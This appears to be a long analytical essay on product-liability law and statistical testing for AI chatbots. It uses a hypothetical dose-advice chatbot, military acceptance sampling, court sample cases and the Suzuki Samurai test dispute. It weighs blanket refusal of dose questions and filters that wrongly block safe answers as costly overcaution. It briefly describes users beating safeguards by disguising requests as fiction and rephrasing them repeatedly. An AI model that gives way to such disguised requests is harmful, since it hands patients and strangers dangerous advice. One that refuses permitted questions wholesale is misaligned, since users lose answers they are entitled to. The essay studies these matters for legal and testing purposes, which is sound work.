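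Clune surveyed the rules in all fifty states and Washington, D.C. Sixteen jurisdictions use a risk-utility test and require an alternative design. Seven keep the classic consumer-expectations test, and five let plaintiffs use either test or both. Arizona, Colorado and Florida follow California in restricting the expectations test to simpler cases. The rest use various hybrids.

Experts disagree about how widely courts accept the alternative-design requirement. Henderson and Twerski, in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, call it the majority position. They were the Restatement's lead drafters, so they are defending their own work. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, writes that courts have not widely adopted it. Some of the disagreement comes from how experts classify states. Clune counts Minnesota among the sixteen, but Steenson (1998), in *A Comparative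 Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*, describes a 1987 case in which Minnesota's supreme court refused to make an alternative design an element of every claim. The court also remarked that winning plaintiffs almost always present one, so an injured chatbot user would be wise to do so in any state.

The alternative design does not have to be perfect. According to the Restatement's comments, which Steenson quotes, a plaintiff can win with expert testimony that a design was practicable at the time of sale, even if no manufacturer had used it. Minnesota's model jury instructions suggest checking whether the technology existed, whether the alternative was at least as safe overall, what it would have added to the price and how it would have affected performance.

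For the dose chatbot, an output filter is probably the easiest alternative design to prove. A separate program would check each reply before the user saw it and block any that gave a dose above the official limit. *All Agents Created Equal?* contrasts software that follows explicit rules with machine learning, which only approximates the desired result. The filter would add an explicit rule at the one point where an approximate answer could lead to poisoning. An expert could build a simple version, send the same prompt 100,000 times with and without it, and count the dangerous replies that got through. Repeated sampling would show both how often the original failed and how much safer the alternative was.

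It is harder to prove that a different training run would have been better. It might remove the error at its source, but an outside expert usually cannot repeat the training, and a change that improves answers about doses could make other answers worse. Tobriner gave a similar example, in which moving a car's fuel tank might prevent one kind of explosion but increase the risk of injury in more common accidents. The maker's next model might be good evidence that better training was possible, but the plaintiff would have to show that it was possible by the time of sale. Wagner (2019) notes that under European law, too, a later improvement does not by itself make the earlier product defective. The time of sale is an awkward test for a chatbot, because the maker supplies each answer afresh and can change the model between users.

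The maker could also instruct the model to refuse all questions about doses and send users to the packet or a pharmacist. This would cost little and prevent most of the dangerous replies, but it would also prevent all the useful ones. The maker would object that this makes the chatbot a worse product, not a safer design of the same one. The court in *Barker* left open whether a product can be defective when no safer design is feasible, and the Minnesota court thought that in rare cases a product might not belong on the market. Refusing one type of question is a much smaller step than withdrawing a whole machine, so a court might be more willing to require it.

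### Is the filter worth its cost?

Clune describes the Restatement as a move back towards Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence, under which a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. The example below applies the formula to the filter, using invented figures.

Suppose users ask the dose question 50 million times a year and one reply in 10,000 is dangerous. That makes 5,000 dangerous replies a year. If 1% of them cause an injury, 50 people are hurt, and at $200,000 per injury the expected loss is $10 million a year. A filter that costs $2 million a year and stops 90% of the dangerous replies would prevent $9 million of that loss, for a net saving of $7 million a year.

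Suppose a smaller company runs the same model and receives only 50,000 such questions a year. It can expect five dangerous replies a year and one injury every twenty years, for an average loss of $10,000 a year. The filter would cost $2 million and prevent $9,000 of harm, so it would not be worth buying. The risk per question is the same for both companies, but the filter breaks even only at about 11 million questions a year.

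The small company's defence works only if it has to pay the full $2 million. If it could rent the same filter for the four cents a query that the large company pays, the filter would be worth using at any scale, because it prevents 18 cents of expected harm per query. A court would also have to decide whose queries to count. Sharkey points out that a company supplying a model for other firms' products may be liable as the maker of a defective component. A developer with a thousand small customers could not sensibly treat each one as a separate, negligible risk.

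The calculation so far assumes that the filter makes no mistakes, but in practice it would also block some correct replies, perhaps by misreading a weekly dose as a daily one. Suppose each wrongly blocked reply costs the user $10 on average. Most users would lose a few minutes, but a few might guess the dose and hurt themselves. If one in 20,000 wrongly blocked replies led to a $200,000 injury, the injuries alone would average $10 per blocked reply.

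| Queries a year | Harmless replies blocked | Injury costs prevented | Cost of filter | Cost of wrong refusals | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | none | $9 million | $2 million | $0 | $7 million gain |
| 50 million | 0.5% | $9 million | $2 million | $2.5 million | $4.5 million gain |
| 50 million | 2% | $9 million | $2 million | $10 million | $3 million loss |
| 50,000 | none | $9,000 | $2 million | $0 | $1.99 million loss |

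At 50 million queries, the filter is not worthwhile if it blocks more than about 1.4% of harmless replies. Searching only for dangerous outputs can't show how often it blocks harmless ones, so measuring that rate requires a second sample, of ordinary questions with safe answers. If neither side has run that test, the burden of proof could decide the case, and the patient would probably win under *Barker* and lose under the Restatement.

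The size of the first sample also matters. Ten dangerous replies in 100,000 attempts suggest a true rate of roughly 0.5 to 1.8 in 10,000, using a 95% confidence interval. At 50 million queries, a filter that blocked no harmless replies would pay for itself anywhere in that range. A single dangerous reply in 10,000 attempts gives the same estimate of one in 10,000, but the interval runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000. The expected loss could then be anywhere from $250,000 to $56 million a year, which is too wide a range to tell whether the filter is worth buying.

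*Risk-Utility Balancing in Design Defect Cases* argues that juries normally weigh the costs and benefits of the particular feature in dispute. It reports that appellate courts often describe the test as weighing a product's total risks against its total utility, but argues that this wording is wrong. The narrower comparison is more sensible. A car's usefulness does not excuse a maker who leaves out a cheap part that would stop the brakes failing. Likewise, a chatbot may do its users far more than $10 million worth of good, but that should not excuse a maker who leaves out the filter, because users would keep nearly all of that benefit with the filter installed.

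### When users try to make the product fail

*Barker* also rejected the trial judge's reference to the loader's "intended use". Lull may not have intended an inexperienced worker to operate the machine on a slope, but it could reasonably have foreseen that one would. The jury instructions of the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2025) similarly make a seller responsible for any reasonably foreseeable misuse. A product's design must therefore allow for common mistakes. A chatbot's maker can predict that patients will misspell the names of medicines, leave out their age and forget to mention other drugs.

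In Compliance Magazine explains that misuse bears on whether a product is defective and on what caused the injury, so it is not a separate branch of product law. Fischer (1979) thought that it mattered mainly to whether the product is defective, because a product that is dangerous only when someone abuses it may not be. Courts do not always accept the defence readily. In a Pennsylvania case about an industrial saw, the federal judge Schmehl (2023) refused to end an injured worker's lawsuit before trial, although the manufacturer argued that the saw had been misused and operated in a highly reckless way. Rane gives an example involving automation, in which Tesla failed to persuade a jury that a driver using its Autopilot system should have been watching the road and prevented a fatal crash.

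Suppose a user deliberately works around a model's safeguards by disguising a request as fiction and rewriting it forty times until the model gives a dangerous dose. The result is weak evidence of what ordinary users expect, since they do not do this. It could still count under the risk-utility test, because developers know that people try to defeat safeguards. Sharkey suggests that the maker of an image generator might have to add safeguards after learning that people were adapting it to produce sexual images of children. Whether misuse is foreseeable therefore depends less on how hard the user tried than on whether the maker knew, or should have known, that people were trying it.

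The user's effort to get a harmful answer matters more to causation. A person who asks the dose question 10,000 times and acts on the single dangerous reply has seen thousands of correct ones, so they can hardly claim that the chatbot misled them. Under *Soule*, a defect is also not a legal cause of an injury that would have happened without it. Someone who had already settled on an amount and kept asking until the chatbot agreed would have taken that amount anyway.

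These arguments are much weaker when the injured person is someone else. If an attacker extracts dangerous instructions and uses them to hurt a stranger, the stranger has not misused the product. The maker would have to argue that the attacker's crime was the real cause, or that no reasonable design would have prevented it.

### One failure or the whole record?

General Motors complained in *Soule* that the consumer-expectations test encourages jurors to focus on one accident rather than consider whether the whole product suits all its users in all situations. The court kept the test for simple cases. But the complaint is more serious when one piece of software makes decisions for millions of people, and legal scholars have debated it most thoroughly for driverless cars.

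Geistfeld argues that a single operating system in effect drives every car in the fleet, so courts should judge a working system by the fleet's record rather than the circumstances of one crash. In *How Novel Is Tort Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, a podcast from the law firm Tucker Ellis, he rejects the usual comparison with a reasonable human driver and discusses requiring the vehicles to drive twice as safely as humans. A manufacturer whose testing before release showed that level of safety would have met its duty to design the driving system reasonably, and would not be liable for the design just because the system later crashed.

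The German legal scholar Gerhard Wagner also thinks machines should not be measured against humans, but he sees a difficulty in comparing one system with another. Oxford Law Blogs' *Robot Liability* (2018) explains that only products with the best algorithm would pass such a test. Every other manufacturer would pay the full cost of its products' accidents, which would make fair competition hard to maintain. Applied to chatbots, the test would make a model that errs once in 10,000 answers defective as soon as a rival erred once in 20,000. There might also be no clear best model, because one could be better on doses and another on drug interactions.

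The American Association for Justice's *Driven to Safety* (2017) takes the opposite position from Geistfeld. It argues that manufacturers should be strictly liable for driverless crashes, even if their fleets have good records, so that people do not have to pay for collisions they could not control. The association represents trial lawyers, who earn their living from such lawsuits, but its argument deserves an answer.

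In the filter example, five of the original 50 people would still be injured each year with the filter installed. Under a risk-utility test they would probably receive nothing, because the maker had already adopted every safety measure worth its cost. Under strict liability the maker would pay them about $1 million in total. The maker would have bought the filter under either rule, since $2 million is less than the $9 million it would save in damages. But strict liability could push a maker to block too many answers, because it would pay for every injury its answers caused, while users would bear most of the harm from wrong refusals.

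Judging the whole record also has a weakness, because an average can hide a concentrated danger. If a chatbot gives five billion replies a year and the only harmful ones are the 5,000 dangerous doses, its overall failure rate is one in a million. But people who ask about doses face a risk a hundred times higher, and a $2 million filter would remove most of it. A low average therefore doesn't show whether the maker left out a worthwhile precaution. The record has to be broken down by type of question and compared with something patients would otherwise use, such as the packet, which gives every reader the same figure.

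Rane proposes a compromise in which courts would start from a presumption against the developer, who could rebut it with evidence that independent testers had tried the system on a representative sample of its real uses. This evidence would be much more informative than a few alarming transcripts or benchmarks selected by the developer. It would also be expensive to produce, and someone would have to decide what counts as a representative sample of a chatbot's uses.

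### Review before release, lawsuits afterwards

Sharkey would use both kinds of evidence at different times, following the U.S. system for medicines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines combined trial data before a drug goes on sale, and patients can sue over injuries afterwards. Trials cannot reveal every danger, because far more people, and more varied ones, take a drug once doctors can prescribe it. Lawsuits give manufacturers a reason to keep looking for new dangers and to report them, and regulators can then tighten their requirements. Sharkey concludes that AI developers must test their models for harmful behaviour before release and continue to monitor them afterwards.

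The proposal suits failures too rare to show up in tests before release. Sharkey admits that regulators may know too little about a new technology to set good standards, and suggests that liability could fill the gap while they learn. The comparison with medicines is also imperfect, because a drug's formula stays the same after approval, whereas a developer may update a chatbot every few weeks, and each update can change the failure rate. Reviewers would need a rule for which changes require new tests.

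Lawsuits over later injuries would depend heavily on what the maker learned after release. Suppose the maker finds dangerous doses through monitoring in March and a patient receives one in June. The maker could no longer call the danger unforeseeable, and it would have to explain why it had not installed the filter in April.

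## Military inspection tables: what a sample proves about a batch

Factories had to judge batches from samples long before anyone tested chatbots. A buyer who receives 1,000 shells cannot fire every one to see whether it works, so the buyer fires a few and then decides whether to accept the rest.

In the 1920s Harold Dodge of Western Electric, AT&T's equipment maker, began asking how many items an inspector needed to check. According to *Introduction Historical Background*, Dodge and his colleague Harry Romig had drawn up tables of sample sizes by 1927. Few American manufacturers took up such methods before the Second World War, when the armed services became huge customers. Dodge and Romig completed a set of tables for Army Ordnance in 1942, and the services taught inspectors to use them in intensive courses.

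The wartime tables grew into Military Standard 105, which the armed forces revised five times. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the Army stopped supporting it in 1995 and civilian bodies took over, with ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 in the United States and ISO 2859-1 for international trade. In this method, called acceptance sampling, inspectors judge a whole batch, or "lot", by a random sample from it.

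### Eighty surgical gloves

American law applies one of these plans to surgeons' gloves. Under *Part 800* (2022) of the Code of Federal Regulations, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pour a litre of water into each sampled glove and check for leaks immediately and again after two minutes. They test 80 gloves from a batch of 501 to 1,200 and accept the batch if three or fewer are defective. Otherwise, the whole batch is legally "adulterated", and the government can seize it.

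The chance that a batch passes depends on the share *p* of its gloves that are defective. The chance of finding exactly *i* defective gloves in a sample of *n* is C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* gloves from *n*. For this plan, *n* is 80, and adding the results for *i* = 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives the chance of acceptance.

| Defective gloves in the batch | Chance that the batch passes |
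|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.9% |
| 1.5% | 96.7% |
| 3% | 78.1% |
| 5% | 42.8% |
| 8% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 3.5% |

A graph of these figures is the plan's operating characteristic curve. Ideally it would drop straight from 100% to zero at the worst quality the buyer will tolerate, but that would require testing every glove. A larger sample makes the curve steeper.

The plan's acceptable quality level (AQL), called the acceptable quality "limit" in newer standards, is 1.5%. This is the highest average share of defective items that the buyer will accept over a long series of batches. The producer's risk is the chance that a batch exactly at the AQL fails, which is 3.3% here. This risk is usually about 5%, so the federal sampling rules in *7 CFR Part 43* describe batches at the AQL as passing about 95% of the time.

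The consumer's risk is the chance that a batch will pass when it is at the quality level the buyer most wants to keep out. Inspectors conventionally set this risk at 10%. A single pass is therefore modest evidence of quality. Under the glove plan, a batch in which about 8.2% of the gloves are defective, more than five times the AQL, still passes one time in ten.

Repeated inspection provides much of the protection. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the last version of Military Standard 105, requires stricter sampling of a supplier's batches when two out of five or fewer consecutive batches are rejected. If five batches then fail under the stricter plan, acceptance stops until the supplier fixes the problem.

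The standard also states that choosing an AQL does not give a contractor "the right to supply any defective unit". If a batch of gloves passes with three leaks in the sample, each leaky glove would probably still have a manufacturing defect under product liability law, because it departs from its watertight design. The AQL determines whether the batch can be sold, not whether a surgeon infected through one of the leaks has a claim.

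### When one failure is too many

Dodge and Romig (1941) explained in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* why a rule that accepts a batch after three leaks can be better than a stricter one. They considered batches of 1,000 items and a buyer who wanted no more than a 10% chance of accepting a batch that was 3% defective. Several plans met this requirement. For example, an inspector could test 75 items and allow no failures, or test 170 and allow two.

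The plans differed in how many good batches they rejected. When the factory's normal output was only 0.45% defective, the zero-failure plan rejected 28.7% of batches, while the plan that allowed two failures rejected 4.2%. Inspectors had to check every item in a rejected batch, so the zero-failure plan required an average of 340 inspections per batch, compared with 205 for the other plan.

Zero-failure plans make more sense when a single failure could be disastrous. The Department of Defense classifies defects as critical if they make a product hazardous, major if they make it less usable, and minor if they hardly matter. According to MedDeviceGuide, a trade website, makers of medical devices commonly reject a batch after one critical defect but tolerate a few percent of cosmetic ones. Dodge and Romig suggested that sampling might be unsuitable for a vital characteristic if the inspector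 could check every item.

Inspection plans with small samples can also allow no failures. For the smallest glove batches, of 8 to 90, FDA inspectors test eight gloves and reject the batch if any leak. A batch with 5% defective gloves would still pass about two times in three, so a clean sample of eight gives very little information about the batch.

The tolerated rate is a policy choice that can change. The FDA's glove rule dates from 1990, when concern about AIDS was high. It once allowed an AQL of 2.5% for surgeons' gloves, but a 2006 amendment lowered the permitted levels to make gloves a better barrier. The limit is still higher for examination gloves than for surgeons' gloves.

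### How many clean answers are enough?

Glove inspectors look for failures that occur a few times in a hundred. The dangerous dose in the chatbot example occurs once in 10,000 replies, which is the lowest AQL that Military Standard 105 covers. The standard says its plans are unsuitable for defect rates measured in parts per million.

Suppose a maker wants to show that its chatbot gives a dangerous dose less than once in 1,000 replies. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of *n* clean replies would be 0.999^*n*, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 replies. A tester who sees 3,000 clean replies can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 1,000.

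Under the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean replies is about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean replies, and ruling out one in a million takes three million. No number of clean replies can prove that the rate is zero. To estimate a rate below the limit, a tester has to extrapolate from something other than a count of failures, as Jones and colleagues tried to do.

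A single failure is consistent with a wide range of true failure rates, as the filter example showed. If a tester decides in advance to draw 10,000 replies and finds one dangerous dose, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 560 per million, a roughly 220-fold range. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. A sample of this size would contain at least one failure only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the lower limit, and at most one failure only 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper limit.

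### Stopping at the first failure

Now suppose the tester had planned to stop at the first dangerous dose, and it appeared on attempt 10,000. The record is the same as before, one failure in 10,000 replies, but the interval now runs from 2.5 in a million to 3.7 in 10,000.

The upper limit falls because the stopping rule changes which results could have occurred. With a fixed sample, the one failure could have come anywhere among the 10,000 replies. Under the stopping rule, the first 9,999 had to be clean, and at a failure rate of 3.7 in 10,000 that would happen only 2.5% of the time. Bayesian statisticians, who calculate how evidence should change prior beliefs, would draw the same conclusion from both tests, because the stopping rule does not change how strongly the record supports one rate over another. On either approach, a stopping rule does little harm if the tester reports it and counts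 every attempt.

Treating one divided by the number of attempts as the failure rate does much more harm. If many testers each sampled a chatbot with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 and stopped at their first failure, the rates they reported would average about 9.2 in 10,000, about nine times the true rate. A few testers who happen to find a failure early cause most of the error. For example, someone who gets a dangerous dose on the second attempt would report a rate of 50%.

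One remedy is to keep sampling until the tenth failure, then estimate the failure rate by dividing nine, rather than ten, by one less than the number of attempts. Over many repetitions of the test, these estimates average out to the true rate. The method needs many attempts when failures are rare. At one failure in 10,000, the test would take about 100,000 attempts.

Inspectors may also stop early if the plan allows it. For batches of 1,201 to 3,200 surgeons' gloves, the FDA takes up to seven samples of 32. Inspectors can reject the batch if they find four defective gloves in the first sample, but they cannot accept it until they have tested 64 gloves and found no more than one defective. The regulation sets these numbers before testing begins, so an inspector who dislikes the result cannot keep testing until it changes.

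### The missing denominator

A tester who publishes a dangerous reply without the number of attempts leaves out most of the evidence. The next table gives the chance of finding at least one dangerous reply, based on how many attempts the tester is willing to make and the chatbot's true failure rate.

| Attempts the tester will make | True rate 1 in 10,000 | True rate 1 in 100,000 | True rate 1 in a million |
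|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 99.995% | 63.2% |

If the tester made only one attempt and the chatbot failed, that result is ten times more likely with the first chatbot than with the second, so it is useful evidence that the rate is high. If the tester was willing to make a million attempts, both chatbots would almost certainly have produced a failure, so the published reply hardly helps to tell them apart. A reader who doesn't know how many attempts the tester was willing to make can't say how much the reply proves about the rate.

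Counting one tester's attempts may not be enough. Suppose 20 people each try the dose question 500 times, and only those who find a dangerous answer post it online. If the true rate of dangerous answers is one in 10,000, there is a 63.2% chance that at least one person finds one. Someone who finds one can truthfully report one failure in 500 attempts, but the clean results from the people who found none are missing.

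A maker can mislead in the other direction. If its chatbot fails once in 1,000 replies, a test of 3,000 replies has a 5% chance of finding no failures. If the maker runs 20 such tests, the chance that at least one finds no failures rises to 64%, and the maker could publish only that test. Changing the test partway through causes a similar problem, as in the dispute over a test of the Suzuki Samurai, a car, that was changed after a series of clean runs. The remedy is to write down the test plan first and disclose every run, including abandoned ones.

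### Are prompts like gloves?

Inspection sampling can apply to chatbots despite the most obvious difference, which is that a batch of gloves is finite while a chatbot can keep producing replies forever. *Attribute Sampling Plans* distinguishes sampling an isolated batch from sampling the process that produced it. For a process, the calculation uses the chance that the next item will be defective, which is much like an elicitation probability. If the attempts are independent, the binomial formula fits replies to one prompt at least as well as it fits gloves.

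The choice of prompts is a much bigger problem. Military Standard 105 defines a sample as items selected at random "without regard to their quality". A tester who writes prompts that seem likely to produce harmful outputs has done the opposite. This is a sensible way to find faults, just as a glove inspector might look first at boxes with water stains, but nobody can calculate the defect rate for the whole batch from the stained boxes.

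Replies to the same prompt also share a cause. Suppose 1% of the ways people phrase a dose question confuse the chatbot, so that one reply in ten to those wordings is dangerous, and all other wordings are safe. The overall rate is one in 1,000. A tester who picks 3,000 wordings at random and draws one reply to each has a 5% chance of finding nothing. A second tester who draws 100 replies to each of 30 random wordings has a 74% chance of finding nothing, because those 30 will probably include none of the confusing wordings. The second tester has learned a lot about 30 wordings but little about the rest, and would be wrong to apply the rule of three to all 3,000 replies.

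Dodge and Romig recognised a version of this difficulty and advised inspectors not to combine items likely to differ because of their materials or manufacture. If a batch seemed to contain distinct parts, the sample should represent each part in proportion to its size. For a chatbot, the parts might be plain questions, questions about children and questions from people taking several medicines.

Harm is also harder to define than a glove defect. The glove regulation defines a defect in detail. Water must appear on the outside of the glove, two holes in one glove count once, and a hole in the top 40 millimetres does not count. A dangerous dose needs a similarly exact definition, because a dose harmless to one adult could kill someone with liver disease. Even with a good definition, a simple count would treat a dose slightly above the limit the same as a fatal one.

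Finally, a buyer can return a bad batch, but by the time a tester has measured a chatbot's failure rate, users may have acted on thousands of replies the tester never saw. When a sample failed, Dodge and Romig's method was to inspect every remaining item and replace the defective ones. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is the output filter described earlier. Unlike firing a shell, checking a reply does not use it up, so the usual reason for checking only a sample is weaker.

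### A plan for dose answers

An inspection plan for the dose chatbot would first have to define the set of questions to sample from. The tester could draw dose questions at random from users' real conversations, after removing personal details, and sample one reply to each. The tester would also need to include the earlier messages in each conversation and keep the model version and settings fixed. Attempts to trick the chatbot belong in a separate test, because combining them with ordinary questions would produce a rate of harmful replies that isn't accurate for either group.

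The next step is to define the harm classes. A wrong dose might be critical if it is high enough to poison a healthy adult, major if it could harm only certain patients, and minor if it is too low to matter. But a low dose can also be critical if the medicine prevents seizures, so a pharmacist would have to write the definitions for each group of medicines. Two people could then label the replies without knowing which side had paid for the test.

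The tolerated rate for each class is the hardest part to set because statistics cannot determine it. The rate may also depend on how many questions the chatbot receives, as it did when a large and a small company considered the same filter. The FDA chose and published a figure for gloves. Without a comparable rule for chatbots, the parties to a lawsuit would have to argue about the figure using the tests in *Barker*.

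Suppose they agree that a chatbot that makes one critical error per 10,000 replies should have only a 5% chance of passing. The tester could draw 30,000 replies and allow no critical errors, or draw 63,000 and allow two. A much safer chatbot, with one critical error per 100,000 replies, would pass the first test about 74% of the time and the second about 97%. As with Dodge and Romig's factory, tolerating a couple of failures is fairer to a good product but requires a larger sample.

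The stopping rule must set when the test ends and what happens next. If a maker could change a few words in the chatbot's instructions and retake the test after each failure, even a bad chatbot would eventually pass. The glove rules deal with this by requiring an independent laboratory and a tightened plan for any rejected batch that the owner tries to repair. A similar rule for chatbots would require makers to count every failed version and the next version to pass a harder test.

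Even a good sampling plan would have limited legal force. Inspectors use the number of defects only to decide what to do next and, as Dodge and Romig stressed, not to "estimate" a batch's quality. A failed test would be a reason to withdraw a chatbot, but a court would still need the full results and an interval to estimate its error rate.

### Samples in court

Courts have long accepted samples as proof about a batch. In *United States v. 43½ Gross Rubber Prophylactics* (1946), the government asked a federal court in Minnesota to condemn a shipment of condoms. Its witnesses had found holes in 14 of the 180 condoms they tested from one brand and 16 of the 228 they tested from another. Some of the untested condoms were surely sound, but testing a condom made it useless, and Judge Nordbye thought it highly improbable that Congress had meant the government to condemn only the defective ones.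 The owners appealed in *Gellman v. United States* (1947) and lost.

That case arose under food and drug law, and the dispute was over the state of the shipment itself. Buyers who claim a design is defective have to prove more, and an expert with a small sample can easily fail to prove it.

In *Grodzitsky v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc.* (2020), owners of 2003–2008 Honda Pilots alleged that a fault in the window regulators, the mechanisms that raise and hold the windows, let the glass drop into the doors. They sued under California's consumer-protection laws and wanted to represent everyone who had bought or leased one of the cars. Their expert, the engineer Glenn Akhavein, had examined 26 of the 441,600 regulators in the cars, and about a dozen of those 26 had failed. The trial judge excluded his opinion and refused to certify the class. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for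 the western states, upheld both decisions.

The sample was only one of the problems. Akhavein testified that regulators "shouldn't fail ever", but he knew of no industry standard requiring them to last as long as the car. He had no figures on how often owners normally replace them, had not compared Honda's with other manufacturers', and had no opinion on what Honda should have done instead.

The total of 441,600 regulators, which the trial judge contrasted with a dozen failures, matters very little. The FDA never tests more than 875 gloves from a batch, even if the batch contains a million. Akhavein thought all the failed regulators had broken at the same joint. If they had been a random sample of 12 failures from across the country, a 95% interval would put the share of failures at that joint at 74% or more, which is well over half.

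But the regulators were not a random sample. Several came from the plaintiffs, and ten came from Florida salvage yards, where the cars may have been older or more badly damaged than most. Breaking at the same place also does not prove they broke for the same reason. The selection and the missing comparison are better reasons for excluding Akhavein's opinion than the number 26.

A missing comparison also mattered in the Ninth Circuit's *Sonneveldt v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2024), a decision that does not bind later courts. The plaintiffs' expert believed a part of Mazda's water pumps wore out too fast but offered no evidence of how fast such parts normally wear. He relied on four failed pumps, and the court, citing *Grodzitsky*, agreed that four were too few to support his theory of the cause. Without his testimony, the plaintiffs lost before trial.

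Judges can also be too strict. In one case, homeowners alleged that a company's products corroded too early. The trial judge excluded their key expert and then refused to certify their class. The Ninth Circuit reversed in 2023.

An expert with 10,000 chatbot replies would have a large enough sample, at least if the replies came from suitable prompts. The other objections in *Grodzitsky* would still apply. An expert who testified that a chatbot should never give a wrong dose would be repeating Akhavein's mistake. It would be much safer to compare the chatbot's error rate with that of its competitors, of the packet, or of the same model with a filter. The expert should also record the prompts, settings and model version, because judges may ask whether others could reproduce the result. With an error this rare, the other side could run the same 10,000 attempts and find no errors, but that wouldn't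 show that the first test was wrong.

Judge Murguia, dissenting in *Grodzitsky*, agreed that Akhavein could not testify about the probability that any given regulator had failed because of the alleged defect. But Murguia thought Akhavein did not need a statistically significant sample to explain from his engineering experience why the design was prone to failure. On that reasoning, an expert who had found a single dangerous dose could tell a jury that the chatbot had no step for checking doses against the official limit, but could not use that one reply to estimate how many patients would receive a dangerous dose.

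## The Suzuki Samurai: a test repeated until the car tipped

FDA inspectors know how many leaking gloves will fail a batch before they test the first glove. By contrast, the magazine *Consumer Reports* changed its 1988 test of the Suzuki Samurai, a small four-wheel-drive car, partway through. Suzuki later sued over what the magazine wrote about the result.

Suzuki had sold about 150,000 Samurais in the United States since 1985. Consumers Union, the nonprofit that publishes *Consumer Reports*, tested the car alongside the Isuzu Trooper II, the Jeep Cherokee and the Jeep Wrangler. In its standard test, in use since 1973, a driver swerves left around an obstacle and back into the lane, as if a child had run into the road. The Ninth Circuit's *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (2003) describes the testing run by run.

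Kevin Sheehan, a professional test driver, drove the Samurai through the course first and noted that it "never felt like it would tip over". His colleague Rick Small then rated it above the other three cars. A former employee later testified that the magazine's editorial director, Irwin Landau, told Sheehan at some point that day, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will." David Pittle, the group's technical director, who was not a test driver, drove next. On his tenth run the car went up on two wheels.

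Consumers Union then moved the cones. Drivers now had to start their turn 50 feet from the obstacle instead of 60, and the obstacle stood three feet farther left.

| Date (1988) | Course | Driver | Runs | Tip-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 20 | Standard | Sheehan | 16 | 0 |
| April 20 | Standard | Small | 21 | 0 |
| April 20 | Standard | Pittle | 10 | 1, on the last run |
| April 26 | Modified | Wood | 15 | 1, on the last run |
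| April 26 | Modified | Small | 2 | 1, on the last run |
| May 12 | Modified | Small | 5 | 1, on the last run |
| May 12 | Modified | Wood | 2 | 1, on the last run |

These runs add up to 71, which is also the total in Suzuki's account, reprinted in The Auto Channel's *Court Rules Consumers Union Must Face Trial On Suzuki's Charges* (2002). By Suzuki's count, the Samurai made 42 more runs than the Trooper, 36 more than the Cherokee and 17 more than the Wrangler, which would give those cars 29, 35 and 54 runs. Suzuki also counted 17 Samurai runs on the modified course and four for the Trooper. Those 17 runs seem to be only the April ones, since the Samurai made seven more in May.

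Suzuki's lawyer George Ball complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki Entitled to Jury Trial in Consumers Union Suit* that "they kept testing until they got it to tip up." OpenAI later made a similar complaint about the *New York Times*'s testing of its models. The table partly supports Ball, because every driver who tipped the car apparently made no more runs after that. But the court noted that the record didn't show whether Pittle had planned to make ten runs or stopped because the car tipped.

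### Consumers Union's side

Consumers Union denied rigging anything, and it had reasons to worry about the Samurai before the formal tests began. The press had reported that the car was unstable, and a safety group had asked the government to investigate it. While breaking in the test car, a staff member had rolled it onto its side at 15 miles per hour on a snowy gravel road.

Pittle said he had not meant to tip the car and was startled when it tipped. According to the magazine's article, he swung slightly too wide around the obstacle, as many ordinary drivers might in an emergency, and had to turn back more sharply than the professionals had. Consumers Union designed the new course to reproduce that manoeuvre and see whether the other cars would tip too, but none of them did.

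Suzuki emphasized the cheering on the test videotapes. In its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2003), Consumers Union answered that staff had also cheered when Pittle completed runs without tipping, and that nobody had told employees to skew the test. Consumers Union said it held the May session to test a new version of the Samurai with softer suspension, while Suzuki said the group wanted footage for a press conference. Before one of that day's tip-ups, Pittle said on tape, "we get no lift off the ground. Oh God." That remark fits Suzuki's explanation better, though the group could have wanted both the test and the footage.

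Consumers Union's best evidence was its later record with other vehicles. The Auto Channel's *Jim Guest President, Consumer Reports Comments on 9th Circuit Opinion* (2003) reports that Consumers Union had put 136 sport-utility vehicles, minivans and pickups through the modified course since 1988 and judged only three "Not Acceptable": the Samurai, the 1995–96 Isuzu Trooper (also sold as an Acura) and the 2001 Mitsubishi Montero Limited. If the course could make any tall vehicle tip, many more should have failed.

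The group also cited a July 1985 Suzuki memorandum that called for a "crisis plan" to deal with rollovers and described the car as "bound to turn over". Butler Prather's *Product Liability / Auto / Rollover / Quadriplegia*, a page from a law firm that sued Suzuki, reports that jurors in one injury case saw such documents. Consumers Union added that Suzuki's own expert witnesses had testified that the company knew of 213 deaths and 8,200 injuries in Samurai rollovers. The memorandum is evidence of what Suzuki knew or feared. The casualty figures are alarming, but judging whether the Samurai was worse than its rivals would require similar figures for those cars and some measure of how much people drove each one.

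### Two ways to count rollovers

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for car safety, tried to make that comparison in September 1988, when it refused to open a defect investigation. It found that the Samurai's rollover record was within the range of most similar vehicles, and that the Ford Bronco II's was more than three times as bad.

Consumers Union replied that the agency had counted only fatal rollovers. By that measure the Samurai had six per 100,000 vehicles on the road, against 19 for the Bronco II. But in federal data on single-vehicle accidents in 1986, 64% of the Samurais had rolled over, compared with 49% of Jeep CJ-5s, the next worst, and 8% of full-sized sedans.

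Both sets of figures could be right. Deaths per 100,000 vehicles depend on how far and how fast people drive, and on how often they crash. The share of accidents that end in a rollover also depends on the kind of accident, but it depends more on the car's stability, so it is better evidence about the design. Deaths per vehicle are more useful for judging total harm.

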